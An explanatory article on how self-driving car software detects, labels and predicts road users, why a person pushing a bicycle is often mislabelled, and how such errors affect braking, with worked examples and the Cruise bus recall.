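# Misclassification in self-driving perception and single points of software failure

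## How an automated car turns sensor readings into driving decisions

An automated car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. The software labels the objects that the sensors detect, uses each label to forecast how the object will move, and plans the car's path around the forecast. Suppose the sensors detect a person pushing a bicycle across the road in good time, but the software labels the person a cyclist. If the resulting forecast is wrong, the car can drive into the person even though every sensor, computer and brake works as intended. Something similar happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The broadcaster KPBS (2019) reported that the software of an Uber test vehicle could not determine whether a woman was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle.

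Most automated cars turn sensor readings into driving decisions in stages, with each stage using the output of the one before. Accounts differ slightly on how to divide the stages. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a Technical University of Munich survey of driving software, lists four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. It includes detecting surrounding objects, tracking them over time and predicting their movement under perception. The main driving system is the software that runs all these stages in normal driving.

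### From sensors to a labelled object

An automated car measures its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras produce images, which show the colour of a traffic light and the wording of a sign. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, says its radar gives the distance, velocity and size of objects in all lighting and weather. Lidar works similarly with laser beams and produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points that each mark where a beam struck a surface. The sensor set that Waymo (2024) announced for its sixth-generation vehicles has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away.

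Software then combines the measurements, a step engineers call sensor fusion. According to Waymo's handbook on perception (2021), lidar is good at measuring depth and three-dimensional shape, cameras are good at capturing visual features, and combining the two raises confidence both that an object is there and about what it is. For instance, the software can use a lidar reading to assign an accurate distance to a patch of a camera image.

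Companies disagree about whether a car needs all three kinds of sensor. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, and Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, estimate that the hardware on a Waymo vehicle costs about ten times as much as that on a comparable Tesla. They consider the early results of Tesla's 2025 trial in Austin strong, though the trial used a small fleet in a limited area with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Waymo (2026) argued in a later post that more than 200 million miles on real roads had proved that cameras alone are not enough. But those miles were driven by cars with three kinds of sensor, so they can't show directly what a camera-only car would have done on the same roads. Waymo also has a commercial stake in the answer.

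Detection uses sensor data to find the position and extent of each object, usually represented as a three-dimensional box around it. Strictly, detection establishes only that something is there and where it is. Autoware's *Perception component design*, part of the documentation of an open-source driving system, describes a method that does only this, by grouping neighbouring lidar points into clusters and giving each cluster a shape without labelling it. Autoware also offers neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) that work on point clouds, camera images or both.

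Classification assigns each detected object a label from a fixed list. Autoware's list has twelve labels, including car, truck, bus, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, and "unknown" for objects that fit no other label. It has no label for a person pushing a bicycle, so the classifier has to use one of the twelve.

One neural network often produces both the box around an object and its label, and Stratil and colleagues use "object detection" for both. The distinction still matters because a network can place the box correctly but assign the wrong label.

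### From a labelled object to the brakes

A single detection is a snapshot. Tracking takes the detections from successive moments, works out which of them belong to the same object, and gives out an identity number and a velocity for each. The stored earlier positions of one object are its tracking history, and the speed comes from the simplest formula in the subject:

distance covered = speed × time

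If the sensors show that an object has moved 0.14 metres in 0.1 seconds, it is travelling at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace. Measurements jitter, so trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's current position from its past motion, compares the prediction with the new detection, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference.

The label already affects tracking. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* has separate motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and unknown objects, and its limits for matching a new detection to an existing track also depend on the label. The tracker runs the pedestrian and bicycle models side by side so that it can switch between them, evidently because its developers expected labels to change from one moment to the next.

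Path prediction uses the tracked objects and a map to predict one or more paths for each object, often with a probability for each path. The forecast usually reaches several seconds ahead. The crudest method extends the object's current motion in a straight line. For a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second, it predicts a position 4.2 metres further on after three seconds. Hand-written motion models of this sort are easy to inspect and need no training, but Stratil and colleagues report that they perform poorly when road users react to one another. Models that learn from recorded traffic now dominate the research.

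The planner uses the predicted paths, the map and the destination to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. This trajectory can depend directly on the predictions. At crosswalks, for example, Autoware defines an attention area, and if a crosswalk user's predicted path enters it, the planner marks that user as someone to yield to and calculates where the car should stop. If the predicted path misses the area, this part of the planner has no basis for yielding.

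Control, the last stage, turns the planned trajectory into commands for the machinery. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing driving software module by module, represents the output at each instant as three values, for steering, throttle and brake. Control has no information of its own about the person in the road, so if the plan is to continue at 20 metres per second, a perfect controller will do that.

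Some newer systems use one neural network to turn sensor readings into a driving path or driving commands, so the stages are no longer separate programs. Tesla took this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. However, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the current state of the art as predominantly modular.

### Why a car classifies at all

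One main reason designers add labels to the objects a car detects and tracks is that different kinds of objects move differently. Cars mostly follow lanes, while pedestrians cross them and can stop or turn abruptly. A forecast several seconds long has to draw on this knowledge, because present velocity is a poor guide to how a car will move when the road bends or whether a pedestrian waiting at a kerb will cross.

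According to its 2024 documentation, Autoware's *map_based_prediction* module needs an object's label before it can predict the object's path. It assumes that cars, buses and trucks follow the road, unless they are off the road or heading in a different direction from the lane. It assumes that pedestrians move in a straight line, but adds paths across a crosswalk for pedestrians and bicycles that move towards it or stop beside it. All of these forecasts assume constant velocity. Other systems use richer models, but in Autoware, changing an object's label can change the assumptions used to predict its path.

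The second reason is that drivers owe different duties to different road users. A car must yield to a pedestrian on a crosswalk and make way for an ambulance, and it cannot work out either duty from an object's size or speed. A car also uses labels to decide what it can ignore. Autoware's documentation excludes grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags from the obstacles a car must avoid. Without a distinction like this, the car would brake for a drifting bag, and braking hard for a false alarm puts whoever is driving behind at risk.

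False alarms can also come from objects that the software has labelled correctly. For example, children moving about inside a fenced playground next to a crosswalk can affect what the software does there, even though they aren't going to cross. Autoware's mapping guidelines include an entry for fences for this reason.

### Three errors that are easy to confuse

Suppose the car does hit the person with the bicycle. "The software didn't recognise them" could describe several different events.

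A missed obstacle is an object that is present but that the sensors or the detector fail to register. No later stage can make up for this, because tracking, prediction and planning receive no information about the object. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated case in which Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, detected a fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed in front of the car. A version of Autoware in the same traffic detected the cyclist earlier.

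The software may also detect a person but give them the wrong label, which is a misclassification. It still marks the person's position correctly, and often estimates their speed well. Many misclassifications do no harm. The car has to steer around a parked truck even if the software labels it a bus, and a person labelled as a cyclist may follow the path the software predicted for a cyclist.

Software can mispredict an object's path because it mislabelled the object, but there are other causes. Fu and colleagues describe a car whose software, during a right turn at a T-junction, correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian but failed to predict that they would cross. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over. In their simulations, Apollo made the opposite mistake, predicting that an oncoming truck would cut across the car's path when it would not. Such a prediction can trigger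 needless emergency braking.

Stratil and colleagues point out that detection errors carry forward into tracking and prediction, so a single accident may well involve more than one of these failures. Telling them apart matters because the remedies differ. A better sensor may help with a missed obstacle, but it would not have helped at the T-junction, where perception was correct.

Of the 42 errors Fu and colleagues counted in their simulations, 23 were missed objects, 4 were wrong trajectories, 2 were wrong classifications, and the rest were of other types. I would not read these numbers as rates for cars on the road. Seventeen of the missed objects came from openpilot, a camera-based system for motorways that the researchers ran at a simulated city junction. Apollo was also the only one of the three systems that displayed its predictions, so the count could not include wrong predictions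 by the other two.

Their survey of real driving is better evidence on a related point. It covers more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when automated driving ended and a human took over) that companies reported to California for 2021. Shortcomings of this general kind caused about five times as many disengagements as faults in the ordinary sense, such as a software crash or a broken part. But the category is broad and also includes poor motion plans and traffic violations.

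### How much road a car needs to stop

An error in any of these stages is dangerous only if the car can't correct it in time. How much time there is depends on the stopping distance, which has two parts. Before the brakes act, the car covers its reaction distance, which is speed multiplied by reaction time. After that it covers its braking distance. Writing v for the speed at the start and a for the deceleration, the rate at which the brakes take speed off:

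stopping distance = v²/(2a) + reaction distance

The first term follows from distance = speed × time. Under steady braking, the car stops in v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels (v/2) × (v/a) = v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in 400/14, or about 29 metres, which takes 20/7, or about 2.9 seconds. That deceleration is reasonable for a dry road. Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives an average family car a braking distance of 27 metres at 70 kilometres per hour, which implies almost exactly the same deceleration. A worked example in *Vehicle Stopping Distance and Time*, from NACTO, an association of American city transport officials, uses a slightly lower 20 feet per second squared, or about 6.1 metres per second squared.

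Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. In the Queensland table, it rises from 9 metres at 40 kilometres per hour to 36 metres at 80.

The Queensland table also allows a human driver about 1.5 seconds to react. At 20 metres per second, this adds 30 metres, for a total of 59 metres. Software can respond faster, but the car still travels 20 metres for every second the software spends on a wrong forecast. Even late braking makes a collision less severe. A car that begins to brake 20 metres short of the person, with the same speed and deceleration as before, reaches them at about 11 metres per second instead of 20.

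A car has to act on a forecast because it may need to brake before a pedestrian enters its path. Without braking, a car at 20 metres per second covers the 29 metres in a little over 1.4 seconds, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2 metres. At the last moment when full braking would still prevent the collision, the person can therefore be 2 metres to the side of the point of impact, and the car's path can still be empty.

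## Why a person with a bicycle gets the wrong label

Classification gives the rest of the driving software a single label, but the network behind it works with numbers. For each detected object, it computes a score for every category on a fixed list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

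probability of a category = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all categories)

The probabilities add up to 1, and the software reports the most probable category as the label. Some detectors score each category separately, so their scores need not add up to 1, but the label is still the category with the highest score.

In an invented example, a network gives a person pushing a bicycle a score of 2.08 for pedestrian, 2.04 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, so the label is "pedestrian". A tenth of a second later, one of the person's legs has moved behind the bicycle frame and the cyclist score has risen to 2.12. The probabilities are now 0.46, 0.48 and 0.06, so the label is "cyclist". The probabilities have hardly changed, but the label has flipped, and it may flip back in the next frame. Engineers call this flicker. A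 later stage that receives only the label can't distinguish a near-tie from a clear case, and may change its forecast at every flip.

Flicker also occurs with real sensors. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that gave one object several labels in turn as its estimate of the object's size grew. The system labelled 47 of 48 tracked objects correctly, but the researchers used only the label each object held for most of its track, so an object mislabelled in a third of its frames would still count as correct.

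### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 1,000 objects that it labels with a probability of 0.9, about 900 should have the correct label. If only 750 do, the classifier is overconfident, and a planner that relies on the 0.9 will take more risk than its designers intended.

Overconfidence can come from training, which rewards a network for pushing the probability of the annotated label towards 1. The network can keep doing this for the training examples after it has stopped improving on new ones. The fixed list of categories adds to the problem, because softmax divides all the probability among them whether or not any of them fits. A person carrying a bicycle on one shoulder might get 0.9 for "cyclist" only because "pedestrian" and "vehicle" scored lower.

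### People decide where "pedestrian" ends

Networks learn categories from examples that people label by following a written guide. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. Under this rule, a cyclist who puts a foot down at a red light becomes a pedestrian. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a collection of street images from Gothenburg, counts the same person as a cyclist. Either rule is defensible, but a network that has learned one perfectly will make errors when tested against the other.

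Researchers have trained and tested many detectors on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and these three also divide people and bicycles differently. Voxel51's *Step 4*, a tutorial for annotation software, summarises KITTI's categories. *SemanticKITTI* (2019) relabels KITTI's lidar scans under its own rules. MMDetection3D's *nuscenes dataset*, part of an open-source detection library, lists the ten nuScenes detection categories, which include "bicycle" and "pedestrian" but not "cyclist". *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reprints Waymo's rules for pedestrians.

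| Dataset | Person riding a bicycle | Person pushing a bicycle | Bicycle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Cyclist | Pedestrian, since the person is walking | No category of its own |
| SemanticKITTI | Bicyclist | Bicyclist, if the rule for people standing within arm's reach extends to walking | Bicycle |
| nuScenes | Bicycle, with the attribute "with rider" | Probably a pedestrian and a bicycle "without rider" | Bicycle, "without rider" |
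| Waymo (boxes) | Cyclist | Pedestrian, with the bicycle outside the box | No category of its own |
| MicroVision | Cyclist | Pedestrian and bicycle, as two objects | Bicycle |

In KITTI and in Waymo's bounding boxes, labelled bicycles mostly have riders, so a network could learn to treat wheels near a person as a sign of a cyclist. That shortcut would work on most of the training data but fail for someone pushing a bicycle. Waymo has a separate "bicycle" category only in its segmentation data, which labels individual pixels or lidar points instead of boxes.

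A network trained on nuScenes would learn to recognise a bicycle with or without a rider, and would need the rider attribute to tell a parked bicycle from one in traffic. A network trained on SemanticKITTI would be more likely to label a person "bicyclist" if they were close to a bicycle. Someone standing beside a bicycle in the KITTI recordings can therefore be a pedestrian under the nuScenes rules and a bicyclist under the SemanticKITTI rules.

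A person carrying a bicycle is even harder to classify. The legs look like a pedestrian's, but the wheels may be at chest height and the frame may hide the torso, so the outline matches neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist. Under Waymo's rules, the pedestrian's box includes carried items under 2 metres and excludes larger ones. Most adult bicycles are slightly shorter than that, so the rules, read literally, exclude the bicycle while the person pushes it and include it once the person picks it up. The correct box therefore changes shape, although the label stays the same.

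Annotators don't always follow their guide either. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation* reports that Waymo's labels often break Waymo's own rules, and its researchers had to select 101 images by hand to get a test set that obeyed them. A network learns from the labels, whether or not they follow the guide. If 60% of nearly identical examples are labeled "pedestrian" and 40% "cyclist", the usual training method rewards the network most for outputting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Pooling datasets with conflicting rules can have the same effect. A near-tie between the two labels may therefore accurately reflect human disagreement.

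### Images that annotators cannot settle

A rule can't help if the image doesn't show the feature it depends on. Schwirten and colleagues give examples where nobody can see whether a foot is on the ground, or even whether there is a bicycle. They also warn that adding rules can cause errors, because annotators forget parts of a long guide.

They measured this ambiguity for a simpler question, whether an object is a human being, to which annotators can answer yes, no or "can't tell":

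ambiguity = 1 − (share who gave a definite answer) × 2 × |share of yes among definite answers − ½|

If six of ten annotators answer yes, two answer no and two can't tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.25, or 0.6. Unanimous answers give 0, and an even split gives 1.

The researchers then trained a pedestrian detector with and without the examples that scored 0.65 or more. They used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered. Without the high-scoring examples, a larger share of the pedestrians the detector reported were real, but it found slightly fewer of the pedestrians present. The loss was greatest for people partly hidden by other objects, because many of the discarded examples showed such people. This is a poor trade for a car that has to notice someone stepping out from behind a van. The experiment does not show whether removing high-scoring examples would also reduce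 confusion between pedestrians and riders.

### How often detectors get it wrong

Standard test scores don't separate confusion between pedestrians and cyclists from other errors. The usual measure, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses an object, places its box badly or gives it the wrong label, so you can't tell from a low score alone which of these happened.

With that limit, Rasch and Pai's recent tests suggest how distance affects detection. They trained three detectors on their images, and the best, RF-DETR, had an average precision of 0.932 for cyclists who appeared large in the image, 0.725 for medium ones and 0.332 for small ones. For bicycles without riders, the figures were 0.818, 0.411 and 0.233. People also found small objects harder to classify. Three annotators independently labelled 258 of the images, and their agreement on categories fell from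 0.963 for large objects to 0.783 for small ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

"Small" here means an area of less than 96 × 96 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. Rasch and Pai observe that distant objects usually pose less immediate danger, but a car at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to brake. At that distance, a person 1.8 metres tall would be about 60 pixels high in an image of the same width from a camera with a 90-degree view. A fast car therefore has to classify people while they are still small in the image, unless it also has a camera with a narrower view.

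In the tests, another detector, YOLO11, correctly detected pedestrians pushing bicycles but sometimes added a cyclist to the same scene. Detectors of this kind delete duplicate boxes in a final step, and Rasch and Pai suspect that this step failed. The software that uses these detections would then receive a pedestrian, a bicycle and a cyclist where there was only one person. Rasch and Pai do not report how often this error occurred.

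A high score on ordinary pedestrians doesn't show that a detector will correctly label people pushing bicycles. *YOLO-APD* (2025) describes a detector that labelled every pedestrian in its test set correctly but labelled 7% of motorbikes as bicycles. The detector also reported many vehicles and bicycles where the images showed only background.

Lidar makes different errors from cameras. In the roadside study, the system mislabelled only one of 48 objects, labelling a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor as a pedestrian. Seen from the front, a cyclist is about as wide as a pedestrian. The reverse error is plausible for a person pushing a bicycle across the road, since from the side the person and bicycle together are about as long as a cyclist.

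*nuScenes* (2020) shows that lidar also gets fewer returns from pedestrians and bicycles than from cars at various distances, because their surfaces are smaller and less reflective. *SemanticKITTI* found single scans too sparse to separate a rider from the vehicle underneath. A network trained on one lidar may not work well with another. In *AutoExpert* (2025), a detector trained on a dataset with a different lidar arrangement scored only 3.6 out of 100 on nuScenes.

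Darkness probably causes confusion because a thin bicycle frame can disappear against a dark road, so the camera captures only an upright figure and perhaps a wheel. But Rasch and Pai took most of their images by day in good weather, so we can't tell from their results how large the effect is. Blocking the camera's view of the feet or the wheels has a similar effect in any light, because those parts distinguish walking from riding.

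People pushing bicycles are also hard to count in training data. The catalogue Dataset Ninja lists 102,066 moving pedestrians, 8,075 cycles with a rider and 28,036 without one in nuImages, a still-image companion to nuScenes. The last figure includes both bicycles that someone is pushing and bicycles locked to a rack, so a developer can't tell from such totals whether a network has trained on ten examples of a person pushing a bicycle or a thousand.

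### Cyclists on the back of a van

A photograph of cyclists on the rear doors of a van can cause a related error. The camera image contains the shapes of wheels, helmets and legs, so a network trained on such shapes may detect cyclists just ahead of the car. The detected surface exists and its estimated distance may be right, but the object is a van. Braking for the cyclists would be a false alarm.

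Dataset designers anticipated pictures of people. Waymo's annotators leave billboards, posters and reflections unlabeled, which teaches a network to treat them as background. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a test of tracking software, treats representations of people as distractors that don't affect the software's score. Neither approach helps much if the training images contain few such pictures. Lidar offers a more direct test, because the laser returns from a photograph lie on one flat surface, unlike those from a group of cyclists.

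### Remedies

The simplest remedy for a near-tie is to withhold the label. A designer can set a threshold, say 0.6, and have the system report "unknown" when no category reaches it. The person with 0.48 for pedestrian and 0.46 for cyclist would then be unknown in both frames, and the flicker would stop. But a wrong label that scores above the threshold would still get through, and path prediction still needs some assumption about how an unknown object moves.

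A broader category loses less information. MOTChallenge groups pedestrians and cyclists together as upright people, and a perception system can do the same by adding their probabilities. The network in the example gives pedestrian and cyclist similar probabilities, but their sum is 0.94, which is enough to rule out treating the object as a vehicle.

Annotations also have to record uncertainty. Waymo's annotators don't label an object if they can't tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. A network trained on those images may learn to treat people who are hard to identify as background, and so miss an obstacle. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) instead marks ambiguous objects as regions to ignore, so that training need not penalise the network for either answer.

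Another approach is to detect the person and the bicycle separately and then link them. *D²-City* (2019), a dataset of dashcam video, gives each rider and each cycle its own box and joins them with a shared group number. Software could use the link to distinguish a person above the wheels from a person beside them, without putting the pair in one category. However, bicycles are difficult to detect on their own, as the score of 0.233 for small ones shows. If the detector misses the bicycle, the person is labeled a pedestrian, which is right for someone pushing a bicycle but wrong for someone riding one.

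Developers can also correct overconfidence after training. A common method divides every score by the same number before applying softmax, choosing the number so that the probabilities match how often the labels are correct on examples kept out of training. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 give the first category a probability of 0.91. Divided by 2, they give 0.69. The same category still scores highest, so wrong labels stay wrong, but later stages get a better estimate of how likely each label is to be correct. The correction depends on the examples used to choose the number, so one chosen on daytime images may not work at night.

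The roadside lidar study proposes making the classifier favour the category that is most probable across an object's whole tracking history. This would reduce flicker between frames, but it wouldn't have helped with the cyclist riding towards the sensor, whose label was wrong for most of the track.

Targeted data collection addresses the shortage of examples, and *AutoExpert* gives some idea of how much a few pictures can help. It trained a general-purpose image detector further on the few example pictures in the nuScenes annotation guide and gave it more descriptive category names. The detector's score rose from 0.0 to 9.4 out of 100 on personal mobility devices such as kick scooters, and from 22.7 to 29.5 on bicycles. Both scores are still far too low for driving. For a person pushing a bicycle, developers would also have to agree on the right label before collecting pictures.

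## How a wrong label becomes a dangerous decision

The software uses an object's label to choose a motion model, which is a set of assumptions for predicting the object's path from its recent movement. A wrong label can therefore lead to a wrong prediction even when the software has the object's position and speed right.

A motion model usually includes limits on how sharply an object can turn or speed up, along with an assumed goal. A car's goal is typically to stay in its lane, while a pedestrian's might be to reach the far kerb. The goal matters more in longer forecasts.

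The planner then compares each predicted path with the car's own. Two paths conflict only if they reach the same place at about the same time, and without a predicted conflict, this comparison does not trigger braking for that object.

### A person crossing 57 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour). Ahead of it, a person is pushing a bicycle across the next lane towards the car's path. The person is 6 metres from that path and walking at 1.4 metres per second.

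If the label is "pedestrian", the software predicts that the person will keep moving in a straight line. The person reaches the car's path after 6/1.4, or about 4.3 seconds. The car covers 57 metres in that time, which is the distance to the crossing point, so the software predicts a conflict. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 13.4²/(2 × 57), or about 1.6 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. If the crossing point had been 100 metres ahead, the car would have reached it about 3 seconds after the person, who would by then have been more than 4 metres past it.

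If the label is "cyclist", the software in this invented example predicts that the person will ride along their current lane. It treats the sideways movement as a temporary drift, so the predicted path bends and runs along the next lane. That path never meets the car's, so the car continues at 13.4 metres per second.

It is sensible to assume that most cyclists will follow the lane. Riders wobble and swerve around potholes, and a car that extended every swerve in a straight line would brake constantly. Autoware makes an exception for vehicles heading in a different direction from the lane. If applied to cyclists, this exception could correct the forecast for someone crossing at a right angle, provided the software estimates their heading correctly.

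Now suppose the software corrects the label when t seconds remain before the collision. The car is then 13.4 × t metres from the crossing point, and substituting this distance into the braking formula gives:

required deceleration = v²/(2 × v × t) = v/(2t)

Halving the time left therefore doubles the braking needed. The formula assumes the brakes act at once. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) allows 0.3 seconds between sensor reading and braking, which changes the formula to v/(2(t − 0.3)). It also classes braking demands of up to 2 metres per second squared as safe, 2 to 4 as moderate, 4 to 6 as critical and anything higher as imminent.

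| Time left | Distance to crossing point | Person's distance from the car's path | Braking needed, no delay | Braking needed, 0.3 s delay | Band, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 s | 57 m | 6.0 m | 1.6 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² | Safe |
| 1.5 s | 20.1 m | 2.1 m | 4.5 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² | Critical |
| 1.0 s | 13.4 m | 1.4 m | 6.7 m/s² | 9.6 m/s² | Imminent |

A car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road can still stop in time if the wrong label is corrected 1.5 seconds before the car would reach the person. If the correction comes 1.0 second before, the car can stop only if it brakes almost immediately. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it starts braking 9.4 metres from the person and hits them at about 7 metres per second.

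The car can also lose this time when the label keeps switching between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", because the planner may start to brake and then stop braking each time the predicted conflict disappears.

### The Cruise bus collision

A correct label can lead to the same late braking if the motion model is wrong. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible connection.

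Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the error. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car, and the software detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front section from the sensors. When the bus slowed, the software wrongly inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The software commanded braking too late for the car to avoid the bus.

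The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that the software had recognised the bus as an articulated vehicle and that the car struck it at about 10 miles per hour. The collision injured nobody and moderately damaged the car, according to Claims Journal (2023).

The rule was reasonable, since the two halves of an articulated bus do move together. But the software applied it backwards, predicting the movement of the section directly ahead from an assumption about the section it couldn't see. A cruder model that treated the rear section as a separate object would probably have predicted the slowdown better. Each category brings its own assumptions, so giving the software a more specific category can add a new way to fail.

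Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and installed a correction on 25 March, two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 units, all running the affected software. The company reported no other collision from this cause and concluded that the update had fixed the fault. This account is Cruise's own, from a formal filing to the federal road safety regulator.

### Why average accuracy hides the dangerous errors

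The harm from a wrong label depends on what the object does next. If the software labels a person pushing a bicycle along the edge of the road "cyclist", it forecasts that they will follow the lane, which is roughly right. The same label is dangerous when the person turns to cross. Labelling a cyclist "pedestrian" makes little difference on a straight road, because the software forecasts a straight path and the lane is straight too. On a bend, the straight-line forecast may run into the car's lane and cause needless braking.

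Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, counts all of these errors equally and doesn't reflect how they are spread over time. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 frames, recorded at ten frames per second, and each gets 50 wrong. Both are 95% accurate. The first mislabels 50 different people for one frame each, and a tracker can smooth out most of these errors. The second mislabels one person crossing the road for 50 frames in a row, which produces five seconds of wrong forecasts, longer than the 4.3 seconds in the example above.

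Errors on rare cases also have little effect on average accuracy. If 1% of the pedestrians in a test set are pushing bicycles and the classifier mislabels half of them, those errors lower its accuracy on pedestrians by only half a percentage point.

### From a confusion matrix to the chance of stopping

A more useful measure would be the probability that the car does what it should. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to calculate this probability by combining a classifier's error rates with the rules that turn its labels into driving decisions.

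The error rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each type of object. In the example, the car approaches a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. Each column in the table below represents what is actually there, and the entries give the probability of each label.

| Label given | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: empty |
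|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The numbers are illustrative. When a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, the classifier recognises them two times in three and labels the sidewalk empty one time in five.

The road consists of 65 cells, with the sidewalk beside cell 57. The car's state is its cell and its speed, measured in cells per time step, and the speed can change by at most 1 at each step. At every step the car gets a new label and the controller treats it as true:

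- "Pedestrian" makes the controller follow a plan to stop in cell 56.
- "Other object" makes it slow down by 1 per step until the speed is 1, and then hold that speed.
- "Empty" makes it speed up by 1 per step until it reaches the maximum speed.

The safety requirement has to be exact enough for a computer to check. Badithela and colleagues write it in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop in cell 56. If there isn't, it must not stop there, and it must never stop in an earlier cell. The second of these rules, for instance, becomes:

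always (there is a pedestrian, or the car is not stationary in cell 56)

The next step is to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. For every state and every possible label, an algorithm looks up what the controller would do and adds the label's probability to that transition. Suppose a pedestrian is present and the car is moving at speed 10 with no room to spare. The labels "pedestrian" and "other object" both make the car slow to 9, so that transition has a probability of 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15. The label "empty" keeps the car at 10, with a probability of 3/15.

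Finally, a program called a model checker adds up the probabilities of all state sequences that meet the requirement to get the satisfaction probability.

One case is simple enough to work out by hand. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 needs 10 + 9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which takes it exactly to cell 56. It must therefore slow down at every one of ten steps. For the first nine, either "pedestrian" or "other object" will do. At the tenth, the car is moving at speed 1 and "other object" would keep it moving, so only "pedestrian" works:

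probability of stopping = (12/15)⁹ × (10/15) ≈ 0.0895

The car stops for the pedestrian about 9% of the time. (The paper gives 0.895, but the correct product is 0.0895.) With the same classifier, a car with a maximum speed of 1 needs the right label only at the last step, so its probability of stopping is 10/15, or 67%. This agrees with the paper's finding that the slowest car is the most likely to stop.

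The calculation also shows which errors matter. Labelling the pedestrian "other object" is harmless for the first nine steps because the car slows down anyway, but the same error at the tenth step causes the car to violate the requirement. If the fast car labels the sidewalk "empty" at any step, it cannot recover, though a slower car might.

The study also varied the classifier's precision and recall. Precision is the share of objects labelled "pedestrian" that are pedestrians, and recall is the share of pedestrians that get that label. Raising one usually lowers the other. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped for pedestrians more often, but also stopped more often when nobody was there. Maximising either measure alone would make some part of the requirement harder to meet.

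### What the method leaves out

The largest assumption in this calculation is that each label is drawn from the confusion matrix independently of the previous one. Real errors tend to persist because the person, the bicycle and the viewing angle hardly change from one frame to the next. In the roadside lidar study described earlier, the one mislabelled cyclist kept the wrong label for most of its track.

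Assuming that errors are independent can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If the fast car drew one label at the start and kept it, it would stop 67% of the time instead of 9%. A different car that needed only one correct label in ten steps would stop 99.998% of the time if errors were independent, but only 67% of the time if it kept its first label. A developer who assumes independence could therefore greatly overestimate a car's safety.

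The example also has no moving pedestrian and no path prediction. The label goes directly to the controller, so the method as published doesn't cover the faulty forecast in the crossing example. Badithela and colleagues leave behaviour prediction to future work.

Another weakness is that a single confusion matrix averages over near and distant objects. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) later addressed this in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* by building a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance. They also introduced a matrix that records whether the detector found any pedestrian in the band, because a car that must stop for a group doesn't need to detect every member of it.

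A test of both ideas ran a real detector, YOLOv3, on front-camera images from 85 nuScenes scenes. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians. It missed the other 121 altogether rather than misclassifying them as other objects. At a maximum speed of 1, the car met its requirement only about 20% of the time. Separating the matrices by distance roughly doubled the probability of meeting the requirement at low speeds.

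Those figures are weak evidence of how a commercial car would perform, because the detector used one camera, was trained on a different set of images and had no tracker to follow a pedestrian from one frame to the next. In a separate test with randomly generated matrices, the satisfaction probability came close to 1 only when the classifier recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

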